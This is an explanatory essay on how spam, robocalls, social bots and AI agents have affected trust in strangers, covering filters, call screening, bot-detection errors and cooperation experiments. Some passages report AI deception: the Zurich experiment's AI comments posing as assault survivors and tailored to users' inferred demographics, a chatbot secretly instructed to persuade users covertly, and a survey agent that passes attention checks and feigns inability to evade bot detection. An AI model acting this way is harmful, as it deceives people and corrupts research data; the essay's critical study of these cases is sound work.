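The 2004 survey came two months after the first federal law on spam, and Pew Research Center's *Spam and Phishing* suggests that it caught a brief spike. After that, the share of people who said they were using email less kept falling. Stated trust only returned to roughly its 2003 level, since the difference between 53% and 55% is within the margin of error. According to Pew Research Center's *Spam 2007* (2007), 91% of internet users used email in both 2003 and 2007.

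The trust question is about whether spam has reduced people's trust, not how much trust they have now. Someone who grew warier in 2003 and no warier afterwards could truthfully say yes in every survey. The figures therefore fit a single, lasting loss of trust better than a steady decline.

In 2007, 82% of people who called spam a big problem said it had made them less trusting of email, and even 35% of those who said it was no problem at all agreed. Some of this distrust was probably sensible caution. More than a third of email users had received a phishing message, which tries to trick people into revealing financial details. People can delete such messages without much irritation and still remember that they exist.

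### What filters did for the inbox

Spam kept growing while people were getting used to it. MessageLabs, a filtering company, reported that spam rose from 40% of all email in 2003 to 73% in 2004. But little of the extra spam was reaching people. In early 2005, only 28% of those with a personal email account told Pew Research Center that they were getting more spam than a year before, and 22% said they were getting less.

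Many filters of that period worked by comparing the words in a message with those in earlier spam and earlier genuine mail. In simplified form, the calculation is

odds of spam = odds before reading × (share of spam containing the word / share of genuine mail containing the word)

with another such fraction for every further word. Suppose four in five messages sent to a garage are spam, so the odds start at 4 to 1. If "refinance" appears in 5% of spam and 0.1% of the garage's genuine mail, that word raises the odds to 200 to 1. If "brake pads" appears in 0.1% of spam and 10% of genuine mail, it lowers them to 1 to 25. Email providers could also pool what they learned. When a thousand customers got the same message and fifty reported it, the provider could move the other copies out of sight.

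A decent filter changes the recipient's decision. Suppose 100 genuine messages and 400 spam messages arrive in a month, which is close to the 80% of incoming mail that AOL said it was blocking at the worst point in 2003. The genuine share is 20%, the threshold at which the recipient in the earlier example gave up. If a filter stops 95% of the spam and wrongly stops 1% of the genuine mail, she sees 99 genuine messages and 20 spam messages, so the genuine share rises to 83%. If spammers then send twice as much, it falls only to 71%.

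Fallows's report offers a rough comparison between people with and without spam filters. Most employers already filtered their staff's email in 2003, and 40% of people with work accounts got no spam there, compared with only 7% of people with personal accounts. Part of the difference is probably because people gave out their work addresses less freely.

Filters may also help explain why trust in email didn't recover along with use, because they catch crude spam more easily than careful imitations of a bank's emails. The share of email users who said they had received pornographic spam fell from 71% in 2004 to 52% in 2007, while the share who said they had received phishing messages stayed at about 35% from 2005 to 2007.

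Spam filters also made people worry about losing legitimate mail. In 2003, 30% of email users feared that their own filters might block mail they wanted, and 23% feared that other people's filters might block mail they had sent. By 2007, 46% said they almost never looked in their spam folder. If a new customer's enquiry to a garage landed there, the customer would probably conclude that the garage wasn't interested.

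Sender authentication came too late to explain much of the recovery. It lets an organization such as a bank publish a list of the servers that may send its mail, and sign each message cryptographically. The receiving server checks both, which makes it hard for a stranger to send mail from the bank's address. Engineers published the main signing standard only in 2007, and Google and Yahoo didn't begin requiring authentication from all bulk senders until 2024. Authentication also can't establish that a sender is honest, because a fraudster can register a similar-looking address and authenticate mail sent from it.

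Better habits partly explain why email use recovered. The share of users who had clicked a link in spam to find out more fell from 33% in 2003 to 23% in 2007, and the share who had bought something from an unsolicited email fell from 7% to 4%. But in 2005, when use was already recovering, Pew found that people were hardly more careful and were slightly more willing to post their addresses online. This suggests that filters helped first and better habits followed. Most people also needed email for work and friends, and they could keep writing to people they knew while being wary of messages from strangers. The surveys had no separate questions about strangers.

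### Charging the sender

Several people proposed making spam more expensive to send, which filters don't do, and spammers could hardly have afforded the extra expense. In 2008, Kanich and colleagues took control of part of a spam network and tracked a campaign advertising a pharmacy. Nearly 350 million emails produced 28 attempted purchases, worth about $2,700. A charge of a tenth of a cent per email would have cost the spammer about $350,000.

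Charging real money for email would have required every sender to have an account, and someone to run the accounts. An email provider that introduced charges before its rivals would have lost customers. Spammers also sent much of their mail from other people's infected computers, so the bill would often have gone to the owners of those computers.

In a 1992 paper, *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail*, the computer scientists Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor had proposed requiring computing time instead of money. Before sending a message to a stranger, a computer would have to solve a puzzle tied to that message. The puzzle would be slow to solve but quick to check. In Hashcash, a later, similar scheme, the sender's computer combines the recipient's address and the date with one number after another until a standard calculation gives a result that starts with 20 binary zeros. Each attempt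 has a one in 2²⁰ chance of success, so this takes about a million attempts on average. The recipient's computer needs only one calculation to confirm the answer.

Someone sending a few emails a day would not notice the delay. But Ben Laurie and Richard Clayton argued in 2004, in *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work*, that no puzzle could be hard enough to restrain spammers and still easy enough for everyone else. In an invented example where each puzzle takes ten seconds, one computer can send 8,640 messages a day, and a spammer with 10,000 infected computers can send 86 million. Limiting the spammer to a million a day would require puzzles that take more than 14 minutes. A shop that emails 200 customers a day would then need two computers running around the clock. Laurie and Clayton compared the necessary difficulty with records from a large internet provider and found that many honest senders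 could not have kept sending their usual amount of mail.

Debin Liu and Jean Camp replied in 2006 that senders with good records could get easier puzzles. This requires a reliable way to tell senders apart, and newcomers would still face the hard puzzles.

Charging per message would probably be even less effective against AI agents that write to selected people. The pharmacy spammer earned less than a thousandth of a cent per message, so almost any charge would have made his spam unprofitable. At a tenth of a cent per message, someone whose agent sends 500 tailored pitches would pay 50 cents, and one favourable reply could be worth far more.

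### Who still answers unknown numbers?

In July 2020, Pew Research Center asked 10,211 American adults what they generally did when an unknown number called their cellphone. Only 19% said they answered, while 67% said they let it ring and checked for a voicemail, and 14% said they ignored the voicemail too (*Most Americans don't answer cellphone calls from unknown numbers*, 2020).

The differences between groups suggest that these figures measure more than distrust. Black and Hispanic adults were more likely than White adults to answer, but they were also more likely to think that people often pretend to be someone else to steal personal information. 63% of Black adults and 56% of Hispanic adults thought so, compared with 45% of White adults. People with lower incomes were also both more suspicious and more likely to pick up. Perhaps they lose more by missing a call, for instance when they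 are waiting to hear about a shift or a flat. Pew didn't ask for people's reasons, but in the threshold model a person who has more to gain from genuine calls should answer even if she expects more bad ones.

A business that needs new customers can't ignore unknown numbers, and answering them can take a lot of time. NBC Palm Springs' *Indiana Man Says He Gets Up to 90 Spam Calls a Day* (2026) describes Jeff Bavar, a business owner who gets an average of about 90 spam calls a day on his company phone. If he spent 30 seconds on each, they would take 45 minutes a day. Bavar admits his case is extreme.

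### A decline that began before the robocalls

The best long record of how Americans respond to calls from strangers comes from pollsters, because nobody seems to have asked Americans regularly since the 1990s whether they answer unknown numbers. Pew completed interviews with 36% of the households it tried in 1997, but only 6% in 2018. Gallup's *Still Listening* reports a similar fall in its own rate, from 28% to 7%, over almost the same period.

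Most of the decline in Pew's response rate had happened by 2012. *Telephone Polling On The Decline* (2019) gives the rate as 28% in 2001, 21% in 2006 and 9% from 2012 to 2016. The decline had also started well before 1997. The polling firm SSRS says response rates were once as high as 70%, according to figures from *The Economist* quoted by Political Wire (2019).

Robocalls can't account for much of the decline in telephone survey response rates. Pew Research Center's *Response rates in telephone surveys have resumed their decline* (2019) describes a recent surge in robocalls, to an estimated 3.4 billion a month, as a possible cause of the latest fall, from 9% to 6%. That was only three of the 30 percentage points lost since 1997, but it was still serious for pollsters, who had to try 50% more households to get the same number of interviews.

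Until 2012, people mostly refused interviews rather than failing to answer. MarketingCharts (2012) reports that Pew reached an adult in 90% of households in 1997 and 62% in 2012. Its overall response rates were 36% and 9%, so about 40% of the households it reached gave an interview in 1997, and about 15% did in 2012. If people had become harder to reach but stayed as willing to talk, the overall rate would have fallen only to about 25%.

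Refusing a pollster's call is weak evidence of distrust, because people who believe the pollster is genuine may still not want to take the survey. Human telemarketers probably also did some of the damage. By 2003 they were enough of a nuisance that the government opened the National Do Not Call Registry, a list of numbers that most sales callers may not call.

Changes in the telephone itself gave people more reason to ignore strangers. Before caller ID, people had to pick up to find out who was calling, so a stranger had the same chance of being answered as a relative. Mobile phones then showed the names of known callers, which made calls from strangers obvious. They also rang in meetings and supermarkets, where an unwanted call was more of an interruption.

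Texting may also have made people less likely to answer the phone, because when friends and customers text instead of calling, people want a smaller share of the calls that remain. No study has cleanly separated this effect from other causes, and Pew called the reasons for not answering "less clear".

### When the health department called

During the Covid-19 pandemic, health departments phoned people who had tested positive and asked whom they had been near. The departments then phoned those contacts and asked them to quarantine. Both kinds of call usually came from unfamiliar numbers, and the callers wanted the kind of personal information a fraudster might ask for.

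*COVID-19 Case Investigation and Contact Tracing in the US, 2020* (Lash et al., 2021) examined the work of 13 health departments and an Indian Health Service unit. In two-thirds of cases, investigators either failed to reach the person with Covid-19 or reached someone who named no contacts.

Besides unanswered calls, contact tracers had to deal with test results that often arrived late, staff shortages, and some people who didn't want to send their friends into quarantine. The Pew Research Center found that people who ignored both unknown calls and voicemails were less willing to cooperate with contact tracing, so some of them would presumably have refused even if the health department had reached them.

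But the threshold model leaves out harm to other people, because the recipient in it compares only her own gains and losses. When someone with Covid-19 ignores a contact-tracing call from the health department, a colleague may never learn that he has been exposed and may go to visit his father. Ignoring unknown numbers can be the right choice for the person called and still put others at serious risk.

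### Calls and complaints since 2021

The problem of unwanted calls has not clearly improved or worsened in recent years. Americans filed around 5.0 million complaints about such calls with the FTC in the year to September 2021. The FTC's *National Do Not Call Registry Data Book* (2025) shows that complaints then fell to 3.1 million in 2022 and 2.1 million in both 2023 and 2024, before rising to 2.6 million in 2025. Robocalls accounted for more than four-fifths of the increase. The national increase of about 26% was the first after three years of declines (Gephardt, 2026, *Utah spam call complaints surge after years of declines*).

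These figures count complaints, although the FTC announced them as a drop of about 48% in unwanted calls since 2021. In its data book, the FTC warns that the complaints are unverified consumer reports and not a survey. Complaints can fall because carriers block more calls, but also because people have stopped answering or no longer think complaining helps.

Most estimates of the number of robocalls come from YouMail, which sells call blocking and so benefits when people worry about robocalls. It extrapolates from calls to its own users to the whole country. By its count, Americans have received 50 to 55 billion robocalls a year for the past five years, including 52.5 billion in 2025, according to Telecompetitor's *Robocall volume shows little sign of decreasing*. ConsumerAffairs' *US robocall volume reaches one year high in July* (2026) gives YouMail's figure for July 2026 as 4.35 billion,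 slightly more than in June and about the same as a year earlier. YouMail classed 49% of those as telemarketing or suspected scams, so its totals include many calls that people may have wanted, such as appointment reminders.

If YouMail's figures are roughly right, the number of robocalls barely changed between 2021 and 2025, while complaints halved. Blocking may have spared people many calls without discouraging the callers, much as filters did with spam. Neither source separates AI agents from recordings, so they don't show whether AI caused the increase in complaints in 2025.

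The FCC has responded by trying to keep bad callers off the network and by encouraging people to block them. In September 2026 it published guides to the blocking tools on common phones and networks, as reported in WBAP's *Illegal Robocalls Still Hit Billions A Year* (2026). In November it voted to bar several Chinese telecoms companies from direct access to US phone numbers, according to Phillips (2026), in *Fed up with robocalls?*

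Since 2025, iPhone owners have been able to set their phones to ask unknown callers for a name and a reason for calling. The answer appears as text before the owner decides whether to pick up. Voxco's *iOS 26 call screening* advises market researchers to keep their introductions short and free of jargon so that the phone transcribes them correctly.

Call screening should work well against a recording, which can't answer a question. An AI agent can give a name and a reason for calling as easily as a real customer can. It also won't hang up because a machine answers, whereas a person phoning a garage for the first time might, and then try the next one. Screening may therefore protect people less as callers switch from recordings to agents.

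### Why email stayed open to strangers

A stranger's email usually reaches the recipient's inbox, whereas a stranger's call usually goes unanswered. The main reason is probably that a filter can scan an email's contents before the recipient sees it. A call has no content until somebody picks up, so a phone company has to judge it by the number and its pattern of calls. Those clues are poor because callers can fake numbers or keep changing them, and polling firms make thousands of short calls just as robocallers do.

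Email also interrupts people less. A recipient can look through twenty subject lines when it suits her, but she has only seconds to decide whether to answer a ringing phone. In the threshold model, a bad call is worse for her than a bad email, so a larger share of calls must be genuine for answering to be worthwhile.

Blocking came later to the telephone than to email. In 2003, AOL and Microsoft's MSN were each blocking 2.4 billion spam messages a day. Phone companies began offering customers blocking tools only after the FCC allowed it, according to ACA International's *The Impact of Call-blocking* (2019). By then many people had stopped answering the phone to avoid unwanted calls.

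The contrast is less sharp than it looks because the surveys asked different questions about email and the phone. Pew asked whether people used email, which they could do without ever replying to a stranger, but its phone question was specifically about unknown numbers. Two-thirds of adults also said they checked voicemails from unknown callers. Strangers can still reach these people by phone, but it works more like email, since the stranger leaves a message and the recipient decides later whether to respond.

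AI agents may weaken the advantage that filters have given email. Filters work best when many people receive similar messages and some of them report the messages. The pitches that Robin Sloan described are different for each recipient and come from the sender's own account, so a filter has much less evidence to use. If filters can't catch them, recipients will have to sort them out by hand, as they once did with spam.

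### What it cost honest callers

Honest callers have lost out too, often without knowing it. Insights Association's *Mitigating Problems with Call Blocking and Labeling*, written for market researchers, complains that nobody tells callers when a phone company has blocked or mislabelled their calls. ACA International, which represents debt collectors, makes a similar complaint. People would presumably rather learn about a debt by phone than from a court, even if many would be glad to miss a debt collector's call.

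Spam warnings are especially damaging to honest callers. Gallup's *Spam and Call-Blocking Apps Challenge Survey Researchers* describes two surveys in which only about one person in ten answered a call after seeing such a warning. Phones have even shown these warnings on calls for surveys by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency.

Gallup responded by changing its numbers more often and buying local ones, so that its calls appeared to come from the recipient's own area. Productivity at its call centres improved by 13–24%. Robocallers use much the same tactics. Gallup's numbers were real and its interviewers honest, but a person who answers a local number hoping for a neighbour and gets a pollster has another reason to ignore the next local call. Gallup benefited from people's trust in local numbers while slightly reducing it.

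The FCC has started to take these losses more seriously. The FCC's *Consumer and Governmental Affairs Bureau Seeks Comment on Robocall Scorecard* (2026) proposes publicly rating phone companies on how well they protect customers from robocalls. The ratings could include how often a company blocks legitimate calls by mistake. If companies could improve their scores only by blocking more calls, they would have little reason to avoid blocking legitimate ones, such as a new customer's call to a garage.

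For pollsters, the harm has been mainly financial. The Pew Research Center repeatedly found little relationship between response rates and accuracy, since weighting the answers corrects many differences between people who take part and people who don't. But even weighted polls overestimate how many people volunteer, because volunteers are more likely to take part. Surveys may also overestimate social trust if people who trust strangers are more willing to talk to pollsters.

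Pew now conducts most of its American polls online, with a panel it recruits by sending letters to randomly chosen home addresses. People still respond to letters from strangers often enough for this to work, perhaps partly because the sender has to pay for every stamp.

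## What have bots done to trust in online communities?

A social bot is a software-run account that posts or converses on a social platform, often posing as a person. Bots could affect a community by persuading members, setting an example that members copy, or making members suspicious of each other. Researchers have tested persuasion and imitation several times, and hidden bots have often had less effect than headlines suggested. Much less is known about suspicion, though it matters most for trust between strangers.

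### A correspondent made of other people's words

In 1984, a program was posting under the name Mark V. Shaney to net.singles, a group for discussing dating and relationships on Usenet, an early network of online forums. The name was a pun on "Markov chain", the method the program used to write. It read other people's posts and recorded which words followed each pair of words. To write, it took the last two words of its own text, picked a next word from that record, and repeated the process. If "time" had followed "a good" three times and "book" had followed it once, the program had a 75% chance of picking "time".

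The posts sounded right for a few words at a time but made no sense as a whole. One read, "I spent an interesting evening with a grain of salt".

It isn't clear how many people the program Mark V. Shaney fooled. Language Log's *From Mark V. Shaney to AI Village, and beyond* (2026) repeats a common claim that many readers took Shaney for a real person. A. K. Dewdney was more cautious in a 1989 *Scientific American* column, which a reader later copied into a newsgroup thread, *Request for parody of Wm Shakesp. Sonnet 130* (Purshottam, 1994). He wrote that some users sensed satire and wanted the program shut down, while others asked whether the posts came from a secret AI project. He thought only "a few" might have believed Shaney was real. Rob Pike, one of the people behind the program, was very angry when an AI agent sent him a letter of thanks 41 years later.

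The bots that worried people in the 2010s used multiple accounts and were harder to spot than Shaney, a single account whose writing seemed wrong to anyone who read two paragraphs of it.

### How many bots were there on Twitter?

In 2017, Onur Varol and colleagues at Indiana University estimated that 9–15% of active Twitter accounts were bots. Twitter told investors that false or spam accounts made up fewer than 5% of the daily users it could show adverts to. In 2022, while trying to get out of buying the company, Elon Musk argued that the true share was much higher.

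These figures don't all measure the same thing. A bot that posts through other software may never see an advert, so Twitter's count could leave it out. A person who runs a fake account by hand is a spammer but not a bot. And plenty of bots, such as the Reddit account haiku_robot, whose name identifies it as a bot, deceive nobody.

Most of the academic dispute was about Botometer, a bot detector that the Indiana researchers had developed. It scored each account on features such as posting frequency, and researchers usually counted every account above some cut-off as a bot. According to *Artificial Intelligence for Social Good* (2020), the tool tended to mistake people for bots if they posted often through connected apps or wrote in several languages.

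*Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies* (2022) describes tests on accounts whose owners were known. Botometer once classed 47% of US Congress members as bots. By May 2019 that figure had dropped to 0.4%, but the tool still misclassified 14% of a list of female directors. It also missed 36% of the bots on a list from *New Scientist* and 61% of those on one from the website Botwiki.

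Errors of this size can greatly inflate estimates of how common bots are. Suppose 50 of 1,000 accounts are bots, and a detector catches 64% of bots but also flags 14% of people. It will flag 32 bots and 133 people, so a researcher who relies on it will report that 16.5% of the accounts are bots, over three times the true share. Four-fifths of the flagged accounts will belong to people. Even with no bots at all, the detector would flag 14% of accounts, which is near the top of the Indiana estimate.

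That doesn't prove the Indiana estimate wrong, because directors and members of Congress don't use Twitter as most people do, and a detector's mistakes vary from group to group. But it does undermine studies that ran accounts through Botometer and then described what "the bots" had done in an election. Some of those accounts surely belonged to people who posted a lot about politics. The critics advised looking closely at the accounts the tool had flagged in each study, which takes far longer than downloading scores.

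### Do people copy selfish bots?

In *We need to focus more on the social effects of AI* (2023), Nicholas Christakis, who directs the Human Nature Lab at Yale, described an experiment with 1,024 people in 64 groups, in which over 60% of people acted generously at first. He wrote that adding a few selfish bots, which the players took for humans, eventually stopped people cooperating altogether, while other bots made people kinder.

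The published paper with those numbers doesn't support the claim about selfish bots. In *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups* (Shirado and Christakis, 2020), groups of 16 people played 30 rounds of a game in which each person was linked to about four or five neighbours. In every round, a player could pay 5 cents per neighbour to give each neighbour 10 cents, or pay nothing. Everybody gains if everybody pays, but each player does better by keeping the money and collecting from the others.

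Most of the groups also contained bots, usually 16, each linked to one person. The bots always paid, except in one version where each bot copied what its human neighbour had done in the previous round. In some versions, the bots also gave people extra chances to choose whom they were linked to.

| What the bots did | People cooperating at the start | People cooperating at the end |
|---|---|---|
| No bots | 65.1% | 36.4% |
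| Offered to make or break links at random | 67.2% | 68.1% |
| Offered links to people who had paid | 69.9% | 31.7% |
| Offered to cut links to people who hadn't paid | 60.4% | 79.4% |

Cooperation fell by almost half in the groups with no bots, as it usually does in such games. So even if selfish bots had been present while people stopped cooperating, we would need to know how much faster cooperation fell with them than without them. Christakis may have had another experiment in mind. In *How AI Will Rewire Us* (2019), he gave the same account with "several thousand subjects" and slightly different rules, but didn't name a paper. The claim that a few selfish bots can end cooperation among humans deserves little weight until someone publishes the figures.

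The finding about helpful bots is much better supported. Bots that only set a good example made no real difference. Bots raised cooperation by helping people get away from partners who took advantage of them, and a single bot that combined this with introductions to generous players also raised cooperation in a group of 16. Telling players which of their neighbours were bots didn't spoil the effect. This suggests that an online community depends heavily on whether its members can cut ties with people who behave badly.

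*Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments* (Suri and Watts, 2011) provides better evidence on selfish bots. The researchers placed bots in networks of 24 players, where some bots gave everything in each round and others gave nothing. People could see what each neighbour gave, and they cut their own contributions in response to stingy neighbours as readily as they raised them in response to generous ones. However, the benefits of a bot's generosity reached only its direct neighbours.

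People seem to react less to selfishness when they can't see who is being selfish. In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation* (Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut, 2026), 236 people played in groups of three humans and one bot, and saw only the group's total contribution after each round. People whose bot never gave anything contributed about as much as people whose bot gave everything, and labelling the bot as a human or an AI made no significant difference. Contributions in all the groups started at 40–50 tokens out of 100 and fell to 30–40. The experiment was too small to rule out modest differences between the effects of generous and selfish bots, but it would probably have detected a collapse in contributions.

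These games were played for small sums and lasted half an hour or less. *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots* (Oda, Makovi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether small kindnesses from bots change how people behave in a real community, Reddit. People who had written promising posts or comments received awards worth a dollar, half from accounts that looked human and half from accounts that announced "I'm a bot, beep boop". The accompanying message either praised the recipient's logic, empathy or moral sense, or said that the post had won a lottery.

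Recipients didn't become more active than people who had received nothing. Those who won a bot's lottery wrote slightly less over the next 12 hours, but this may be due to chance, because Oda and colleagues compared many pairs of groups without correcting for the number of comparisons. The clearest difference was that people were more likely to send a thank-you message to an account that looked human. An earlier experiment found that Reddit awards did encourage people to write more, but those awards were anonymous, and Reddit has since replaced the system it used.

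### Crediting people with a bot's kindness

Generous bots could distort trust as well as selfish ones, even though their generosity might seem harmless or even good for trust. Companies train AI models to be helpful, so an undisclosed agent may well be more generous than the people around it.

For *Miscalibrated trust hinders effective partner choices in human-AI collectives*, Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues ran two experiments with 675 people in all. In each round, a player called the selector had 10 points and could keep them or give them to one of two candidates. The points tripled if given away, and the chosen candidate decided how many of the 30 to return. Before choosing, the selector could ask the candidates a question and read their answers. Players met new partners in every round, so nobody could build a reputation.

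In some groups, half the candidates were bots running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, and the selectors weren't told. The bots gave back 19 points on average, compared with 11 for the human candidates. The bots' messages were also more than twice as long, so an attentive selector could have told the generous candidates from the rest. Yet selectors gave their points to humans 53% of the time, which is not statistically different from chance. They could have chosen better in 43% of rounds, compared with 32% in groups without bots.

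Selectors had noticed that candidates in general were generous, but not which ones. In the first round, they expected human candidates to return 11.8 points, slightly less than the actual 12.9. By the last round analysed, they expected 13.7, but humans returned only 9.7. Experience with bots had raised selectors' expectations of humans, even though a selector who gave a human 10 points could by then expect to get back slightly less.

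This misplaced confidence is the opposite of a loss of trust, but it may end just as badly. Jiang and colleagues warn that untrustworthy people could exploit it until people no longer benefit from trusting others. Their experiment was too short to show this happening. Selectors in the mixed groups handed over their points slightly less often than those in the human-only groups (86% against 93% of rounds), but the difference could be due to chance.

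In the second experiment, some selectors saw each candidate labelled as human or bot. They chose humans 59% of the time in the first two rounds, but by the second half they were choosing bots 58% of the time. The labels helped them learn that the bots were generous, but they still expected too much of the humans.

### Hidden AI accounts on r/changemyview

The best-known case of hidden AI accounts in a real community began in November 2024 on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with 3.8 million members where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. *I understand your perspective* (2026) explains that users award a "delta" to a commenter who changes their view, which gives researchers a ready-made measure of persuasion.

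Researchers at the University of Zurich used dozens of accounts to join these arguments with comments written by AI models. They had posted more than 1,700 comments by March 2025, according to The Express Tribune's *University researchers run bot experiment on Reddit users without consent*. The accounts had false personal histories to suit the argument, including those of a survivor of sexual assault, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*. For some comments, another model first guessed the original poster's age, sex, ethnicity and politics from earlier posts so that the reply could be tailored to them.

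The team's draft paper reported that the AI comments earned deltas three to six times as often as comments by people, and that no user had raised the possibility that an AI had written them. The comparison overstates the AI's persuasive power, because many human comments on the forum are quick remarks by people who aren't trying very hard. Members had also come to the forum asking for reasons to change their minds, which few people do elsewhere. A delta records what somebody said during a discussion, with no check on what that person thought a month later. As Willison noted in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* (2025), researchers also reviewed the comments before posting them, so these weren't agents running on their own.

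Invented experience may explain some of the bots' success, since an AI can claim any experience that would help its argument. When a stranger writes that she has survived an assault, readers treat it as testimony, and most would feel ashamed to demand proof.

The forum's moderators told members about the experiment one weekend in April 2025. The researchers had informed the moderators as a "disclosure step" in the study (Ho, 2025). The forum's rules already banned bots and undisclosed AI comments. The moderators called the project "psychological manipulation", according to Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments*. Reddit banned the accounts and made legal demands of the researchers, and its chief legal officer called their actions "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". The draft paper was taken down. Retraction Watch's *Experiment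 using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reported that the university stood by its approval of the study but had given the lead researcher a warning.

*How Far Did They Go?* (2026), a later analysis of the comments, notes that members objected mainly to the invented identities. They had come for arguments and might have forgiven a well-argued comment by a machine, but they were less willing to forgive false stories about trauma, which had drawn on their sympathy for real survivors.

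### Persuasion without anyone noticing

A more recent experiment suggests that hidden persuasion is much weaker outside a debating forum. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), people used a chatbot for eight weeks, and for some of them it had secret instructions to argue against their position on universal basic income, a regular state payment to everyone. It was told to do this only when the subject could come up without arousing suspicion, such as in a conversation about the economy.

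After eight weeks, their views had moved by 0.034 standard deviations, enough to take someone from the 50th percentile of opinion to about the 51st. Other participants had a single conversation in which the chatbot openly tried to persuade them, and their views moved by 0.36 standard deviations, enough to take someone from the 50th percentile to about the 64th.

Part of the gap may come from timing, since the researchers measured the effect of the open conversation soon afterward. The hidden campaign also had to wait for openings, and someone who mostly asks for recipes offers few. Staying hidden would limit a real campaign too, so the researchers think that a company would have to persuade people openly to have much effect, and that open persuasion would be easier to regulate and more likely to annoy customers.

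The participants knew they were talking to an AI, but not what it was trying to do. The accounts on r/changemyview hid both their identity and their aim, so the chatbot experiment can't rule out that a supposed fellow citizen with a moving story would persuade people more. Weak influence could also add up. Oda and colleagues cite simulations in which timid bots sway opinion further than pushy ones because they don't drive their followers away. But those simulations depend on assumptions about how people influence each other, and nobody has shown that this happens on a real platform. The present evidence favors the view that bots' powers of persuasion have been overstated.

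### When members suspect each other

A bot that persuades nobody can still make people wary once they find out about it. The Zurich comments were a tiny part of what members of r/changemyview read. *I understand your perspective* describes an older collection of the forum's discussions with about 61 comments per post, and at that rate the 1,700 Zurich comments would fill only 28 discussions. The share of commenters who were human had barely changed, but members act on what they believe that share to be, and many must have raised their estimate of how often a stranger's story is false.

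This harms people whose stories are true. A member who has survived an assault may now be doubted when she would once have received sympathy, and she can't easily prove her story without giving up her anonymity. Nobody seems to have measured whether forum members believed each other less afterwards, or whether some left. Deltas were easy to count, but there is no similar measure of the replies people decided not to write.

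The limited evidence on suspicion comes from elsewhere and is mixed. Humans are certainly mistaken for bots. Botometer misclassified politicians as bots, and in the group-chat experiment by Yan and colleagues, participants took their human teammates for AI in more than a quarter of their judgments. Oda and colleagues speculate that Reddit awards no longer motivate people partly because AI agents have made users more cautious and cynical, but they also mention Reddit's new, more commercial award system, which could explain the result by itself.

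However, suspicion doesn't always stop people from cooperating. In the experiment by Mutzner and colleagues, 44 of the 236 participants said afterwards that they had doubted whether their group was made up as described. Excluding them didn't change the main results. Participants who trusted their group more did contribute somewhat more, but that could be because people trust generous groups more. The players also had money at stake and couldn't switch groups, whereas a forum member who suspects she is arguing with a machine can leave.

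Suspicion can also be useful. About six months into an experiment by Oda and colleagues, Reddit quietly restricted two of their supposedly human accounts. It was right to do so, since the researchers were running them under false pretences. But ordinary members have even less information than Reddit does, and their guesses aren't good enough to tell a bot from an unusually polite stranger.

### Surveys that software can answer

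Online surveys rely on strangers much as forums do. A company pays people a small sum to answer questions, and researchers assume that sensible answers came from a person. In a 2025 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, the political scientist Sean Westwood showed that this assumption is no longer safe.

Westwood built an AI agent that takes on a character with a given age, education and politics, remembers its earlier answers and stays consistent with them. Survey companies try to catch careless or automated respondents with attention checks, such as an instruction to pick a particular answer. The agent passed 99.8% of 6,000 such checks. It also got past questions meant to detect machines by asking for something an AI can do easily and most people can't, because it pretended that it couldn't either. Its written answers suited its character's level of education.

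An agent like this costs about five cents per completed survey, so anyone using it to collect the usual payment of a dollar or two could make a profit. Someone could also use it to change a poll's result. Westwood calculated that in seven national polls before the 2024 US presidential election, between 10 and 52 false responses would have been enough to change which candidate was ahead. The numbers are so small because the race was close, and the swing would still have been within the polls' margins of error.

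The paper shows what an agent can do but doesn't estimate how many survey respondents are already agents. The risk also depends on how a survey recruits people. Many commercial panels let anyone sign up, perhaps several times, whereas Pew recruits by post, which makes it much harder for one person to enrol a hundred imaginary people. Open panels may have to start asking for identity documents or video calls. Honest respondents would then give up time and privacy because of other people's agents, and those who trust strangers least would probably be the first to drop out.

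Researchers measure trust mainly through surveys, which AI agents could distort. If agents answer the question about whether most people can be trusted, their answers will reflect what the characters they are playing seem likely to say. Surveys may already over-represent trusting people, and tougher checks to screen out agents would add to that bias if they drove wary people away.

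## Are AI agents making people trust strangers less?

No survey has yet shown that AI agents are making people less trusting in general. Americans became much less trusting over several decades, but most of that decline came before AI agents could call people. There is better evidence that readers distrust individual writers they suspect of using AI, and that some organisations have restricted what strangers may send them because they were receiving so much AI-written material.

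### Fifty years of the same question

Since 1972, the General Social Survey has asked Americans whether "most people can be trusted" or "you can't be too careful in dealing with people". *Americans' Trust in One Another* (Silver, Keeter and colleagues, 2025) reports that the share choosing trust fell from 46% in 1972 to 34% in 2018. When the Pew Research Center asked almost 37,000 people the same question in 2023–24, 34% again chose trust.

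The GSS figure has since fallen further. Well-Being in America's *The Long Retreat of Trust*, an anonymous analysis of the survey's data, gives 26% for 2022 and 24.8% for 2024, the two lowest figures on record. AI probably didn't cause most of the drop since 2018, because nearly all of it had happened by the 2022 survey and ChatGPT came out only in November of that year. The GSS also switched from mostly face-to-face interviews to mostly online ones after 2018, and people may admit to more suspicion when no interviewer is present.

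Pew's matching 34% isn't conclusive, because one survey was done face to face and the other online and on paper. Pew's own repeated questions are a better guide. Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2025) reports that, when asked whether most people can or cannot be trusted, 52% of Americans said they can in 2018 and 55% in February 2025. Pew also questioned the same 4,451 people in March 2020 and five years later. Of these, 73% gave the same answer both times, 14% had become more trusting and 11% less.

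The wording matters a great deal, since 55% is far above 34%. The traditional question may measure caution about scams as well as a low opinion of other people.

Trust has risen in some other rich countries. Pew Research Center's *Where most people trust others and where they don't around the world* (2025) covers 25 countries, where the share of people who said most people can be trusted ranged from 14% in Turkey to 83% in Sweden. Since 2020, that share had risen by 12 points in Sweden and 13 in Germany but fallen by 6 in France. Swedes and Germans can use the same AI models as Americans, so the arrival of chatbots evidently didn't stop people there from becoming more trusting. But Pew finished these surveys in April 2025, before Google made its AI price calls generally available in the United States, so the results can't show much about agents.

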